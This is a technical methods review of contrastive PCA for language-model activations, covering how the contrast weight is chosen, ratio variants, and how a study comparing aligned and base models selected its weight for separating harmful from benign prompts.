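PCA on paired differences, which the previous section described, is easy to confuse with cPCA. Pairing subtracts one activation from another, whereas cPCA subtracts one covariance matrix from another. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) gives the covariance of the differences between paired activations U and V:

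Cov(U − V) = Cov(U) + Cov(V) − Cov(U, V) − Cov(V, U)

The first two terms are the covariances of the two sets, and they add instead of cancelling. Only the last two terms remove variance, and how much they remove depends on how much the members of a pair have in common. cPCA can remove a nuisance without pairing because it compares only the overall variances.

Studies of paired differences also vary in whether centring removes δ. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) centres the last-token differences between matched prompts, so its components describe how each pair's difference deviates from δ. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering models through their activations, includes a variant called Center PCA that subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members, leaving plus and minus half the difference. These vectors already average to zero, so centring leaves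 them unchanged and keeps δ.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) uses the leading component of paired differences to find directions related to truth. Its pairs attach opposite answers, such as yes and no, to the same question. The true answer varies from question to question, so the difference due to truth changes sign and centring does not cancel it. The leading component is only the direction in which the differences vary most, and *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) illustrates that this need not be the best direction for steering.

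The word "contrastive" causes further confusion. Contrastive learning usually means training a neural network to give similar examples nearby vectors and dissimilar examples distant ones. cPCA does not train a network, but *Network Comparison with Interpretable Contrastive Network Representation Learning* (2020) calls it "a variant of PCA for contrastive learning", and *Supporting Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction Results with Contrastive Learning* (2019) uses the term in its title for an analysis based on cPCA. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), the word refers to data sets of paired answers. That study uses ordinary PCA, which always separated the activations by answer letter (A or B), even when it did not separate them by behaviour. *P3CA* (2026), a tool for image models, runs PCA within a selected part of an image without subtracting a background covariance,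 and calls the variance there "local contrast".

*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a method closer to the comparison between aligned and base models. The method fits a linear map with a constant term, x → Ax + b, that predicts a model's activations after safety fine-tuning from its activations on the same inputs before it. The singular value decomposition of A − I, where I is the identity matrix, then gives the directions in the original activations that the map changes most relative to their size. The decomposition leaves out the constant shift b.

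cPCA and Pan and colleagues' method can rank the same changes in opposite orders. Suppose fine-tuning stretches one direction by 10% and triples another, so their variances rise from 100 to 121 and from 1 to 9. cPCA with α = 1 ranks the first direction higher, because its variance grows by 21 and the other's by 8. Pan and colleagues' method ranks the second higher, because the corresponding entries of A − I are 0.1 and 2. If fine-tuning reversed the sign of a coordinate, its variance would stay the same and cPCA would show no change, but the corresponding entry of A − I would be −2.

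### Other concepts as the background

Besides Lee and colleagues' comparison, the most direct recent use of the cPCA objective on language model activations is *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026), which uses other concepts as the background. The researchers wanted directions that, when added to a model's activations, make it express a concept such as an emotion or a personality trait. The texts that illustrate a concept may also share a topic or a style, which the mean-difference direction then includes. They trace their approach to cPCA and to a 2023 extension by Oldfield and colleagues, who contrasted parts of speech in vision-language models.

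For each concept, Xenos and colleagues use the token-averaged activations of its prompts as the target set and every other class as the background. They form a matrix by subtracting r times the average scatter of the other classes from the target's scatter, where r is the contrast weight. They measure every class from the average of all the class means, so a class's scatter is its covariance plus a term for its distance from this common centre. To get the steering direction, they project the difference between the concept's mean and the common centre onto the matrix's leading eigenvectors, of which they keep up to a few dozen. Lee and colleagues instead use the leading eigenvector itself.

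With many classes, using a common centre preserves the target's displacement from it, because the other classes lie in various directions and their average scatter along any one of them is modest. With two equally weighted classes, the displacements are opposite and cancel at r = 1, as in the midpoint calculation above. This may apply to their tests on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of truthful and untruthful statements. If those were the only two classes, the eigenvectors reflected only differences in spread. Yet steering with r = 1 raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 51.8 to 79.9 out of 100, which suggests that directions of unequal spread can overlap usefully with a difference in means.

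Xenos and colleagues also tested whether the background removes an unwanted topic. For ten concepts from the *AxBench* benchmark, they built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single group of topics. Without the projection, the steering direction from the skewed set had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2. With the projection, the cosine was 0.071 and the score was 0.543. Deleting the topic direction, which requires topic labels, gave a score of 0.583. This is good evidence that a contrast can reduce the effect of unwanted variation that nobody has labelled, although the experiment is small and a language model assigned the scores.

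The choice of background classes mattered less than one might expect. In tests on 20 *AxBench* concepts, adding 5 to 10 randomly chosen concepts to a background of a single class of concept-free text gave most of the improvement. The score peaked at 0.814 with 20 added concepts and declined with 50.

The contrast weight r mattered more on this benchmark than the number of eigenvectors. With 32 eigenvectors and r = 1 for every concept, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.61. Choosing r separately for each concept raised the score to 0.75, and choosing the number of eigenvectors as well raised it only to 0.78.

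## What the contrast weight does

The contrast weight α sets how much target variance a direction needs to make up for its background variance. cPCA ranks directions by the score t − αb, where t is the target variance and b the background variance. At α = 2, a direction with one more unit of background variance than another needs more than two extra units of target variance to rank above it.

### An example with three axes

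Adding a third axis to the two-axis example shows what happens at high α. The target set again comes from an aligned model and the background set from its base model, on the same mixed prompts. In the aligned model, the variance is still 9 on the nuisance axis and 5 on the harmfulness axis, where the group means are 4 apart. In the base model, the nuisance variance is 8 and the group means are only 1 apart, so the variance on the harmfulness axis is 1 + ¼ = 1.25. The new, quiet axis has a variance of 0.5 in the aligned model and 0.01 in the base model, and it does not separate harmful prompts from benign ones. The table gives each axis's score.

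| α | Nuisance (9 − 8α) | Harmfulness (5 − 1.25α) | Quiet (0.5 − 0.01α) | Leading direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 5 | 0.5 | Nuisance |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.38 | 0.495 | Nuisance |
| 1 | 1 | 3.75 | 0.49 | Harmfulness |
| 3 | −15 | 1.25 | 0.47 | Harmfulness |
| 5 | −31 | −1.25 | 0.45 | Quiet |
| 100 | −791 | −120 | −0.5 | Quiet |

At α = 0, which is ordinary PCA on the target, the nuisance axis has the highest score. The harmfulness axis overtakes it at α = 4/6.75 = 0.59, and the quiet axis overtakes the harmfulness axis at α = 4.5/1.24 = 3.63. Along the highest-scoring axis, Cohen's d is therefore 4 when α is between 0.59 and 3.63 and 0 outside that range. The accuracy of the midpoint rule is 98% within the range and 50% outside it.

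At α = 100, all three scores are negative, and cPCA returns the axis whose score is closest to zero. The target variance hardly matters any more. The quiet axis would still score highest if its target variance were 0.001 instead of 0.5, because the penalties on the other two axes are so large. As α goes to infinity, cPCA picks the direction with the least background variance. If the background has no variance along some directions, these directions form its null space. Abid and colleagues explain that the limit is then the same as projecting the target data onto the null space and running ordinary PCA there.

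### The geometry of the trade-off

Any direction can be drawn as a point, with its target variance on the horizontal axis and its background variance on the vertical axis. Good directions lie towards the lower right. All directions with the same score lie on a straight line with slope 1/α, and cPCA moves this line as far to the lower right as it can while still touching the set of possible points. At α = 0 the line is vertical and touches the rightmost point, which is the first principal component of the target. As α rises, the line tilts towards the horizontal, and the point of contact moves down and to the left, to directions with less variance in both sets. (The 2017 preprint gives the opposite order of travel, but its own formula implies this one.)

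Abid and colleagues prove that varying α in this way finds every optimal direction, meaning that no other direction has more target variance without more background variance, or less background variance without less target variance. Changing α therefore moves from one optimal trade-off to another, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer any of them.

In the three-axis example, the possible points fill a triangle with corners at (9, 8), (5, 1.25) and (0.5, 0.01). The harmfulness axis can lead only because its corner, (5, 1.25), lies below the line between the other two, which has a background variance of 4.24 at a target variance of 5. If the base model's group means were more than 3.6 apart instead of 1, the corner would lie above the line and the harmfulness axis would not lead at any α. This could realistically happen, since base models often separate harmful from benign prompts nearly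 as well as aligned models do.

The leading direction jumps from one axis to another in this example because both covariance matrices have the same eigenvectors. When the eigenvectors differ, the leading direction can rotate gradually as α changes. Li, Jones and Engelhardt (2020) simulated 200 target points and 200 background points in two dimensions in *Probabilistic Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*. Both sets had a variance of 5.3 along one diagonal. Along the other, the target contained two separate groups and had a variance of 2.1, while the background had a variance of only 0.1. The leading direction followed the shared variation at α = 0, lay between the diagonals at 0.6, and had turned by almost 90 degrees at 0.9, where it separated the two groups. With these variances the switch should come at 0.62, so at 0.6 the two diagonals have almost equal scores (2.12 and 2.04), and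 chance correlations among 200 points are enough to tilt the leading direction.

More than one α may also be useful. Abid and colleagues made an artificial target dataset of 400 points with 30 features. Ten features split the points into two halves, another ten split them into two different halves, and the last ten were noise with a large variance in both the target and background data. The background varied more on the first ten features than on the second ten. Low values of α returned the noise, moderate values the first split, and high values the second. At an intermediate value, a two-dimensional plot separated all four groups. Both splits were real, so an analyst without a particular question would have had no reason to call one α correct.

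### Why a value of α does not carry over

The right α depends on the relative scale of the two data sets. Doubling every background activation quadruples every background variance. In the three-axis example, this moves the range of α in which the harmfulness axis ranks first from 0.59–3.63 to 0.15–0.91, so α = 1 returns the quiet axis. Doubling the target activations instead moves the range to 2.4–14.5, and α = 1 returns the nuisance axis.

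Multiplying both sets of activations by the same number does not change the effect of α. If the aligned and base models in one family both had activations ten times larger than those in another family, the same α would work for both families. But training can enlarge activations more at some layers than at others, and by different amounts in different models, so a weight of 100 can be a more severe penalty in one comparison than in another.

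A simple correction is to divide each covariance matrix by its trace, which equals the total variance, to remove the effect of overall scale. In the example, the traces are 14.5 and 9.26, and the useful range becomes 0.38–2.32. The range still depends on how each model's variance is distributed among the directions.

Fujiwara, Zhao and colleagues go further in *Network Comparison with Interpretable Contrastive Network Representation Learning*, rescaling every coordinate to a variance of one, separately in the target and the background. They note that without this step, a difference in scale could require an α as small as 0.0001. Their data describe the members of networks by measures with different units, such as numbers of connections, so some rescaling is necessary. With activations, however, rescaling each coordinate removes any difference in its variance between the two sets. In the three-axis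 example, every variance would become one in both sets, so every axis would score 1 − α and cPCA could not rank them. Real directions usually combine many coordinates, so less would be lost, but dividing each set by a single number avoids this loss.

Sample size also matters if a program sums squared deviations without dividing by the number of items. Li and colleagues show that the weight must then be multiplied by n/m, where n is the number of target items and m the number of background items, to give the same result as dividing would. In the mouse data, the target set is twice as large as the background set, so the weight must be doubled. When an aligned model and its base model process the same prompts, the two sets are the same size and the weight doesn't change.

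### Fewer prompts than dimensions

The quiet axis in the example is truly quiet in the base model, but a direction in a real data set may look quiet only because the researcher has too few prompts. After centring, 1,000 prompts can vary along at most 999 independent directions. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, at least 3,097 independent directions have a measured background variance of exactly zero. With 500 prompts, at least 3,597 do.

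If the base model's activations had a true variance of 1 in all 4,096 directions, the covariance matrix estimated from 1,000 prompts would have 3,097 eigenvalues of zero, and the others would average 4.1. cPCA would treat the directions with zero eigenvalues (the null space) as free of background variance and penalise the rest heavily, although both groups would have about the same variance on new prompts. Real activations concentrate most of their variance in far fewer directions, so the true variance in the null space is probably small, though it is unlikely to be zero. At α = 100, a measured variance of 0.05 lowers a direction's score by 5, but the same true variance in the null space doesn't lower the score at all.

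Abid and colleagues mention this problem for kernel cPCA, which first maps the data into a much larger set of features. That mapping creates a large null space where cPCA applies no penalty, so the background does little to cancel unwanted variation. The same reasoning applies to ordinary cPCA when there are more coordinates than prompts.

The algebra also suggests that results may stop changing as α grows. In the three-axis example, even the quiet axis has a negative score above α = 50. A direction in the null space keeps its full score at any α, so once the penalty is large enough to rule out all other directions, the leading direction stays close to its null-space limit. Raising α from 100 to 1,000 might then return almost the same direction. This is an inference, not a measured result for language models. If it holds, good performance over a wide range of high weights would not be independent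 confirmation, because all of those weights would test nearly the same direction.

Along a direction in the background's null space, the base model's activations have the same value for every prompt. If the aligned model processes the same prompts, as in Lee and colleagues' comparison, any variation in its activations along that direction must come from the change that training made to them. At very high α, cPCA therefore approximates a PCA of that change, restricted to the background's null space. If training changed the activations differently for harmful prompts than for benign ones, the leading direction could also separate the two groups on new prompts. This may explain why a weight of 100 gave Lee and colleagues directions with a d of about 3 on held-out prompts, even though the same weight fails completely in the three-axis example.

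A researcher can check whether a direction's low variance in the base model is real by measuring that variance again on new prompts. They can also reduce the number of dimensions before running cPCA. For the leukaemia data, Abid and colleagues kept 500 of 32,738 genes, so they had more background cells (1,985) than features. Adding a small constant to every diagonal entry of the background covariance matrix is a common remedy in other methods, but it doesn't change how cPCA ranks directions at a fixed α, because it lowers every direction's score by the same amount.

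Large weights can also do harm when there are enough samples, as in the mouse data, which have more background samples than features. Li and colleagues ran cPCA on these data with a range of weights and used the silhouette score to measure how well the first two components separated mice with and without Down syndrome. The score is high when members of a group lie close together and far from the other group. It was best (0.425) at the lower weights and declined as the weight rose. At the highest weight they allowed, 241 after adjustment for sample size, all the background samples fell on a single point in the plot. cPCA had found directions with almost no background variance, but these separated the mice less well than the directions it found at lower weights. Separation also peaked at lower weights in the leukaemia data.

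### Choosing α without labels

Abid and colleagues do not try to find a single best α. Their procedure starts with 40 values between 0.1 and 1,000, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so that each is about 27% larger than the one before. It then takes these steps:

1. For each α, compute the subspace spanned by the leading components, usually two.
2. For each pair of subspaces, compute the principal angles, which measure how far one is tilted from the other, and multiply their cosines. The product is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 if some direction in one is at right angles to all of the other.
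3. Group the subspaces by this similarity, using spectral clustering.
4. From each group, keep the subspace most similar to the rest, together with its α.

In most of their experiments, the user gets three plots and picks the most informative. In the three-axis example, with one component per α, the top component is the nuisance axis for 8 of the 40 values, the harmfulness axis for 8 and the quiet axis for 24. The procedure would return all three axes as candidates but would not indicate which one concerns harmfulness. The number of α values for each axis doesn't identify it either, because the quiet axis has the most. A researcher with labels can compare how well each candidate separates the prompts.

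Abid and colleagues write in *Exploring patterns enriched in a dataset with contrastive principal component analysis*, the 2018 version of their paper, that they expect the automatic scheme to be enough in many applications. The starting range still matters. They extended it to one million for readings from body sensors during two kinds of exercise, using readings from the same person lying still as the background. They had deliberately not standardised the readings, which were in different units, and this is probably why the usual range was not enough.

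Li and colleagues derive a much narrower range of weights from a probabilistic model. They fit a small number of directions, plus equal noise in every direction, to make the target data likely and the background data unlikely. For a given weight, these directions span the same subspace as the leading components of cPCA. But the model's formulas work only if the weight, adjusted for sample size, is below 1, and some data sets require a lower limit. In both biological data sets, the groups separated steadily better as the weight rose within the permitted range, and the best silhouette scores were close to those of cPCA (0.404 against cPCA's 0.425 for the mice, and 0.23 against 0.20 for the leukaemia cells). These results make values just below 1 a sensible starting point, but they do not show that higher values are wrong, because the limit comes from the form of the model.

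Fujiwara and colleagues choose α automatically by looking for the direction with the highest ratio of target variance to background variance. They use an iterative method that Werner Dinkelbach published in 1967:

1. Compute the ratio t/b for the current direction, and use it as α.
2. Run cPCA with this α to get a new direction.
3. Repeat until α stops rising.

With several components, t and b are the variances summed over all of them. Fujiwara and colleagues report that the procedure usually converges in fewer than ten rounds.

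In the three-axis example, the procedure starts with ordinary PCA, which returns the nuisance axis, whose ratio is 9/8 = 1.125. cPCA with α = 1.125 then returns the harmfulness axis, which is the useful direction and has a ratio of 4. In the next round, cPCA with α = 4 returns the quiet axis instead, because it changed more in proportion. Its ratio is 50, and the procedure stops there.

The ratio grows without limit as the background variance approaches zero, so Fujiwara and colleagues add 0.001 to each diagonal entry of the background covariance matrix. The constant does affect the result here, because it enters the ratio that sets α. It is small compared with the variance of their standardised coordinates, which is one, but raw activations have no such fixed scale. It is also too small to help in the example, where it lowers the quiet axis's ratio only from 50 to 45. With 0.2 instead, the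 ratios are 1.1 for the nuisance axis, 3.4 for the harmfulness axis and 2.4 for the quiet axis, and the procedure stops at the harmfulness axis.

### Ratio methods

A researcher can also maximise the ratio directly, without α. The directions that do so solve the equation

C_target v = λ C_background v

This is a generalised eigenvalue problem, and λ is the ratio of the two variances along v. Salloum and Kuo (2019), in *Efficient Image Splicing Localization via Contrastive Feature Extraction*, solve it by computing the eigenvectors of C_background⁻¹C_target, and call the method cPCA++. They developed it to find the edges of regions pasted into a photograph. It needs one calculation instead of the 40 in Abid and colleagues' procedure. Rescaling either data set multiplies every ratio by the same factor, so the order of the directions stays the same.

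Another advantage of the ratio is that it can recover the best linear direction from an unlabeled target set of mixed prompts, with benign prompts as the background. In the ideal case from the previous section, where both groups have the same covariance W, subtraction recovers only the mean difference δ. The ratio method instead uses the matrix W⁻¹(W + ¼δδ′), whose leading eigenvector is W⁻¹δ, Fisher's discriminant.

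Salloum and Kuo argue for the ratio with an example they call a needle in a haystack. Both data sets have a large variance along a direction a, and only the target has a small extra variance along a direction c. Ordinary PCA returns a, and cPCA++ returns c. In this example, cPCA returns a at α = 0 and c at every α above a certain threshold. Salloum and Kuo claim that it also returns a as α goes to infinity, and conclude that it needs a search over α. The claim about infinity is mistaken because the minus sign reverses the order and puts the direction with the most background variance last. The example is easy for both methods because the background has equally low variance in every direction except a. It has no equivalent of the quiet axis in the three-axis example, which has the highest ratio there and which cPCA++ would return first.

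Rank deficiency is also a more serious problem for ratios. A direction with zero background variance has an infinite ratio, and the background covariance matrix has no inverse. In that case, Salloum and Kuo add a small constant to the matrix's diagonal, which is called diagonal loading. They say this is rarely necessary with enough diverse data, and all five data sets in their comparison with cPCA have more background samples than features. With 1,000 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, it is always necessary. A small constant makes the infinite ratios finite, but they can still be large. If the constant is 0.001, a direction with zero background variance and a target variance of only 0.01 has a ratio of 10, while the harmfulness axis has a ratio of 4.

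*Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA* (de Oliveira, Garg and colleagues, 2025) says that the need to tune α has limited the use of cPCA. It proposes an alternative, generalised contrastive PCA (gcPCA), which is available as an R package and is described as "hyperparameter-free" on CRAN's *Generalized Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* page. *Generalized contrastive PCA is equivalent to generalized eigendecomposition* (Woller, Menrath and Gharabaghi, 2025) agrees with the criticism of cPCA but points out that gcPCA solves a generalised eigenvalue problem, a technique that already existed. *Response to comment on "Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA"* (de Oliveira and Sjulson, 2025) accepts this and prefers to describe gcPCA as one member of a family that also includes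 linear discriminant analysis, the classification method based on Fisher's discriminant.

Removing α does not remove the need for a choice if the ratio requires a constant. Golkar, Lipshutz and colleagues (2022), in *An Online Algorithm for Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, make the choice explicit. Their method, cPCA*, replaces the background covariance in the ratio with

(1 − β)I + βC_background

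where I is the identity matrix and β lies between 0 and 1. At β = 0 the method is ordinary PCA on the target, and at β = 1 it is the plain ratio. Values in between have the same effect as adding (1 − β)/β to each diagonal entry of the background covariance.

To compare cPCA with cPCA*, Golkar and colleagues also rewrote cPCA with a weight between 0 and 1, where one half corresponds to α = 1. They tested both methods on artificial data, handwritten digits over natural images, and the mouse proteins. In each case, a linear classifier exceeded 90% accuracy over a wider range of settings with cPCA* than with cPCA. cPCA often worked best with a weight above one half, although the optimum in a simple model of signal plus noise is exactly one half. They know of no theory that explains this. One possible reason is that the background contains less of the unwanted variation than the target does, as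 in the three-axis example, where that variation cancels only at α = 1.125.

The ratio can work over a wider range of settings. In the same example, the harmfulness axis leads in cPCA* for any β between 0.12 and 0.89, but in cPCA only between 0.37 and 0.78 on Golkar and colleagues' scale. This advantage depends on the units of the activations, because the identity matrix adds the same amount of variance whether the activations are large or small. If all activations in both sets were ten times larger, the useful range for cPCA* would shrink to between 0.001 and 0.07, while the range for cPCA would stay the same.

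## Choosing the weight by held-out probe accuracy

A researcher with labelled prompts can try several weights and keep the one whose directions best separate held-out harmful prompts from held-out benign ones. Lee and colleagues chose their weight of 100 this way. They describe the choice in only one sentence, so the steps below fill in details it omits.

### The procedure

The researcher starts with labelled prompts, the activations of an aligned model and its base model at one layer, a list of candidate weights, and the number of components to keep, k.

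1. Set aside part of the prompts, for example 20%, with equal numbers of harmful and benign ones.
2. Using only the remaining prompts, compute C_target − αC_background for the first α on the list and keep its k leading eigenvectors.
3. Project the aligned model's activations onto these eigenvectors, which turns each prompt into k numbers.
4. Train a logistic probe on the projections of the training prompts.
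5. Project the held-out prompts onto the same eigenvectors and record the share that the probe classifies correctly.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every other α with the same split, and keep the α with the highest held-out accuracy.

cPCA itself still uses no labels. They enter through the probe, which ranks the candidates. The held-out prompts have to stay out of both covariance matrices, including the base model's, because otherwise they would help to determine the directions that they are supposed to test.

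The probe must take the cPCA projections as input. A probe trained on the full activations receives the same input whatever α is, so its accuracy is the same for every α. As Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros point out, such a probe can use any combination of features, and the directions cPCA selects do not affect it. Keeping all the eigenvectors also makes the score independent of α, because it only rotates the activations. The score depends on α only when k, the number of eigenvectors kept, is small enough for the projection to discard information.

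The three-axis example from the previous section shows how much k can matter. Its harmfulness axis has a d of 4, and its nuisance and quiet axes do not separate the prompts at all.

| α | Accuracy with k = 1 | Accuracy with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (nuisance) | 98% (nuisance, harmfulness) |
| 1 | 98% (harmfulness) | 98% (harmfulness, nuisance) |
| 10 | 50% (quiet) | 98% (quiet, harmfulness) |
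| 100 | 50% (quiet) | 98% (quiet, harmfulness) |

With one component, the procedure correctly picks α = 1. With two, all four weights tie, including α = 0, which is ordinary PCA. A researcher who kept two components could therefore choose α = 100, report an accuracy of 98%, and then use only the leading eigenvector, which is the quiet axis. The selection step should use the same number of components as the later analysis.

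In real activations, accuracy can change just as abruptly from one component to the next. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) classified statements using single principal components of paired differences. On the cities data set, with activations from the period token, the first component had 51% accuracy and the second had 97%. With activations from the answer token, the first component reached 99%. On another data set, the first three components had between 52% and 56% accuracy, and the fourth had 94%. These are not cPCA components, but a rule that chose the cPCA weight by scoring only the first component would reject a weight that placed a highly accurate direction second.

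### The sweep in *SKIN-DEEP*

In a study published in June 2026 and later revised, Lee and colleagues asked whether the activations of an unmodified model could indicate how easily later training would weaken its refusals. For this they wanted directions that separate harmful from benign prompts and along which alignment has increased the variance.

They worked with 21 instruction-tuned models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, though not every analysis covers all of them. The four core models have 7 to 9 billion parameters and belong to the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families. The 500 harmful requests are those from AdvBench, HarmBench and BeaverTails described earlier. Of the 500 benign instructions, 250 come from Alpaca and 250 from OASST, a collection of conversations with an assistant. The target set again comes from the aligned model and the background set from the base model.

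Lee and colleagues tried contrast weights of 1, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000. They scored each by how accurately a probe classified prompts as harmful or benign on a held-out 20% of the prompts, which is 200 prompts if the split covered the full set. They chose α = 100 and used it at every layer.

Lee and colleagues' grid is coarse at the low end. It has no weights below 1 or strictly between 1 and 10, and five of its eight weights are 50 or higher. Abid and colleagues begin their label-free procedure with 40 weights, including ten below 1 and another ten between 1 and 10. In the three-axis example, harmfulness leads only for weights between 0.59 and 3.63, so α = 1 is the only candidate in Lee and colleagues' grid that would find it. Their grid also omits α = 0, which is ordinary PCA, so the sweep cannot show whether subtracting the base model's variance improved the separation.

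The table gives the main results for the core models. The held-out d comes from the split-half check described in the first section, and its interval comes from 50 bootstrap resamples. The peak d comes from a separate ranking of sixteen models and is for the leading contrastive component at each model's best layer. The last column gives the absolute cosine between the leading contrastive component and the mean-difference direction, averaged over layers.

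| Model | Probe accuracy | Held-out d (95% interval) | Peak d | Cosine with mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.937 | 3.23 (2.96–3.51) | 2.44 | 0.16 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.959 | 2.97 (2.68–3.24) | 3.01 | 0.26 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.904 | 2.71 (2.50–2.95) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.926 | 2.88 (2.56–3.12) | 3.38 | 0.33 |

The held-out separations are large in these four models and in others. In a wider check of fourteen models, the smallest held-out d was 1.69, for Qwen-2.5-3B, or about 80% accuracy under the midpoint rule. These figures may be somewhat too high because the prompts behind them were also used in choosing α.

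Two other tests in the study do not depend on α. A permutation test on the full activations compared the real split between harmful and benign prompts with 1,000 random splits and found a significant difference in all four core models. Ordinary PCA still separated the prompts after Lee and colleagues scaled every activation to length one, so the groups differ in more than activation length. These tests confirm that the two groups differ, but not that cPCA with a weight of 100 is a good way to find the difference.

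The separation depended strongly on the input format and on which tokens' activations were used. The ranking of sixteen models used raw prompts. When Lee and colleagues wrapped the prompts in each model's chat format and took the activation at the last token, the peak d rose to 7.32 for Llama, 7.35 for Qwen and 7.12 for Mistral. Averaging over all the tokens instead gave values between 2.05 and 4.63, and the first token gave values below 0.3. The increase may arise partly because the chat format ends with a marker for the start of the model's answer, and the activation there can reflect whether the answer will be a refusal.

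A Cohen's d of 7 would also make accuracy nearly useless for choosing α, because the midpoint rule would misclassify fewer than one prompt in 4,000. With 200 held-out prompts, many weights could tie at 100%, though Cohen's d would still distinguish them. Raw prompts avoid this problem because their accuracies of 90% to 96% leave room for one weight to do better than another.

### What the paper leaves unstated

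Lee and colleagues do not report the accuracy at each α. If α = 100 scored 94% and every other weight scored below 80%, the choice would matter a great deal and the sweep would strongly support it. If all eight scores fell within a percentage point or two, the choice would be almost arbitrary. Accuracy plausibly changes little among the highest weights, because they may all give nearly the same direction when there are fewer prompts than coordinates.

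The probe accuracies in the table cannot fill this gap. They come from logistic regression with five-fold cross-validation, and Lee and colleagues describe linear probes as measuring the information available at individual layers. This suggests that the probes were trained on the full activations, in which case their accuracies would not depend on α.

The first version of the paper reported a measure called "PCA acc.", with values from 0.812 to 0.911. The name suggests a classifier that works on principal components, which would explain why the values are lower than the probe accuracies. Such a classifier would be closer to what the selection procedure requires. But the name alone does not show whether the components were ordinary or contrastive, or how many there were.

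Lee and colleagues also don't state how many components the selection probe uses. Elsewhere in the study, they use the leading component for their fragility score, the top five for comparisons with the mean-difference direction, and up to ten when they look for a model's peak separation. In Mistral-v0.3, the leading component has an average cosine of only 0.10 with the mean-difference direction. With chat formatting, at the peak layer, that direction lies 8.8 degrees from the space spanned by the top five components, so about 98% of its squared length is in that space. Format and layer account for some of this difference, but a probe with five components could plausibly succeed where a probe with one would fail.

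It is also unclear which component the Llama figures describe. Llama's held-out d of 3.23 is well above its peak d of 2.44, even though the peak is supposed to be the highest value over all layers. A direction fit on half of the prompts should not separate the other half better than the best layer separates the full set. The two measurements must differ in some other way, perhaps in the component or the prompt format.

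It is also unclear whether Lee and colleagues used one sweep for all the models. They might have tuned α on a single model, averaged the scores over several, or run a separate sweep for each and found that 100 was acceptable everywhere. The same question applies to layers. The right weight depends on the relative scale of the aligned and base activations, which can vary by model and layer, so separate sweeps would probably not agree exactly.

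Lee and colleagues say they have released, in a public code repository, the part of their pipeline that extracts activations and computes the score. They mention that the release includes layer-by-layer values of Cohen's d, test statistics and cosines for sixteen models, but they don't mention accuracies from the α sweep. Other researchers could run their own sweep, since the models have open weights and the prompts come from public collections. A single plot of held-out accuracy against α, with one curve per model and α = 0 included, would answer most of these questions.

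### Why accuracy is a reasonable criterion

The mathematics of cPCA does not favour any α, so researchers have to choose it using a criterion from outside the method. A researcher who wants to separate harmful from benign prompts can reasonably choose the α that does so. In the three-axis example, the label-free procedure returns the nuisance, harmfulness and quiet axes without ranking them, while a probe on one component immediately identifies the harmfulness axis.

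Choosing α this way also gives the labels little influence over the direction itself. cPCA computes the leading directions without labels, and with eight candidate weights, the labels only determine which of at most eight directions is used at each layer. A logistic probe, by contrast, uses the labels to set thousands of coefficients. If one of the eight directions separates new prompts well, the separation is visible in the difference between the two models' covariance matrices, which a logistic probe's success would not establish.

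But accuracy tests only one of the two conditions Lee and colleagues set for their directions. It is measured on the aligned model's activations, so a direction that separates them scores well even if the base model separates the prompts equally well along it. The subtraction is meant to enforce the second condition, but its strength depends on α, and choosing α by accuracy can give a low value. A researcher could check the second condition by measuring d in the base model along the chosen direction. In the three-axis example, the harmfulness axis has a d of 4 in the aligned model and 1 in the base model, so training increased the separation along that axis.

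Held-out accuracy also doesn't show that a direction has low variance in the base model. When there are fewer prompts than coordinates, the variance may be low only because there are too few prompts. The procedure uses the held-out prompts to test whether the separation carries over to new data, but it never measures the base model's variance on them, which would take almost no extra work.

### The supervised baselines

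Once labels help to choose the direction, the method is supervised, so beating ordinary PCA, which uses no labels, is not enough. The method also has to be compared with the mean-difference direction and Fisher's discriminant, which use the same labels and don't need a base model.

Here the labels divide the target set itself into harmful and benign prompts, so Fisher's discriminant separates the same two classes as the probe used to score α. Abid and colleagues distinguish cPCA from the discriminant because the discriminant compares the target set with the background, and that distinction does not hold in this case.

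Let δ again be the difference between the group means and W the covariance within the groups. Fisher's discriminant is the direction v that maximises

d² = (v′δ)² / (v′Wv)

To find it, write u = W^(1/2)v, so that the denominator becomes the squared length of u and the numerator becomes (u′W^(−1/2)δ)². For a given length of u, the numerator is largest when u points along W^(−1/2)δ. Converting back to v gives

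v ∝ W⁻¹δ, with d² = δ′W⁻¹δ

cPCA cannot return a direction with a higher d at any α. If it did better in practice, that would be because the researcher had too few prompts to estimate W and δ well.

That is a real possibility with activations. With 1,000 prompts in two groups, the estimate of W has a rank of at most 998, so with 4,096 coordinates it has no inverse. The usual remedy adds a constant γ to each diagonal entry:

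v ∝ (W + γI)⁻¹δ

As γ increases from zero, W matters less and v moves from the full discriminant toward the mean-difference direction. In the two-number example from the first section, d falls from 2.24 at γ = 0 to 2.16 at γ = 1 and 1.65 at γ = 10, and it approaches 1.41, the value for the mean-difference direction, as γ grows further. With estimated covariances, the best γ is usually an intermediate value.

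This regularised discriminant is the fairest baseline for cPCA with a tuned α. Each method returns one direction and has one number to tune, so a researcher could tune both with the same eight-value grid and the same held-out prompts. The mean-difference direction has nothing to tune and is a natural minimum standard. In the three-axis example, both baselines return the harmfulness axis and reach 98% accuracy without any search over α.

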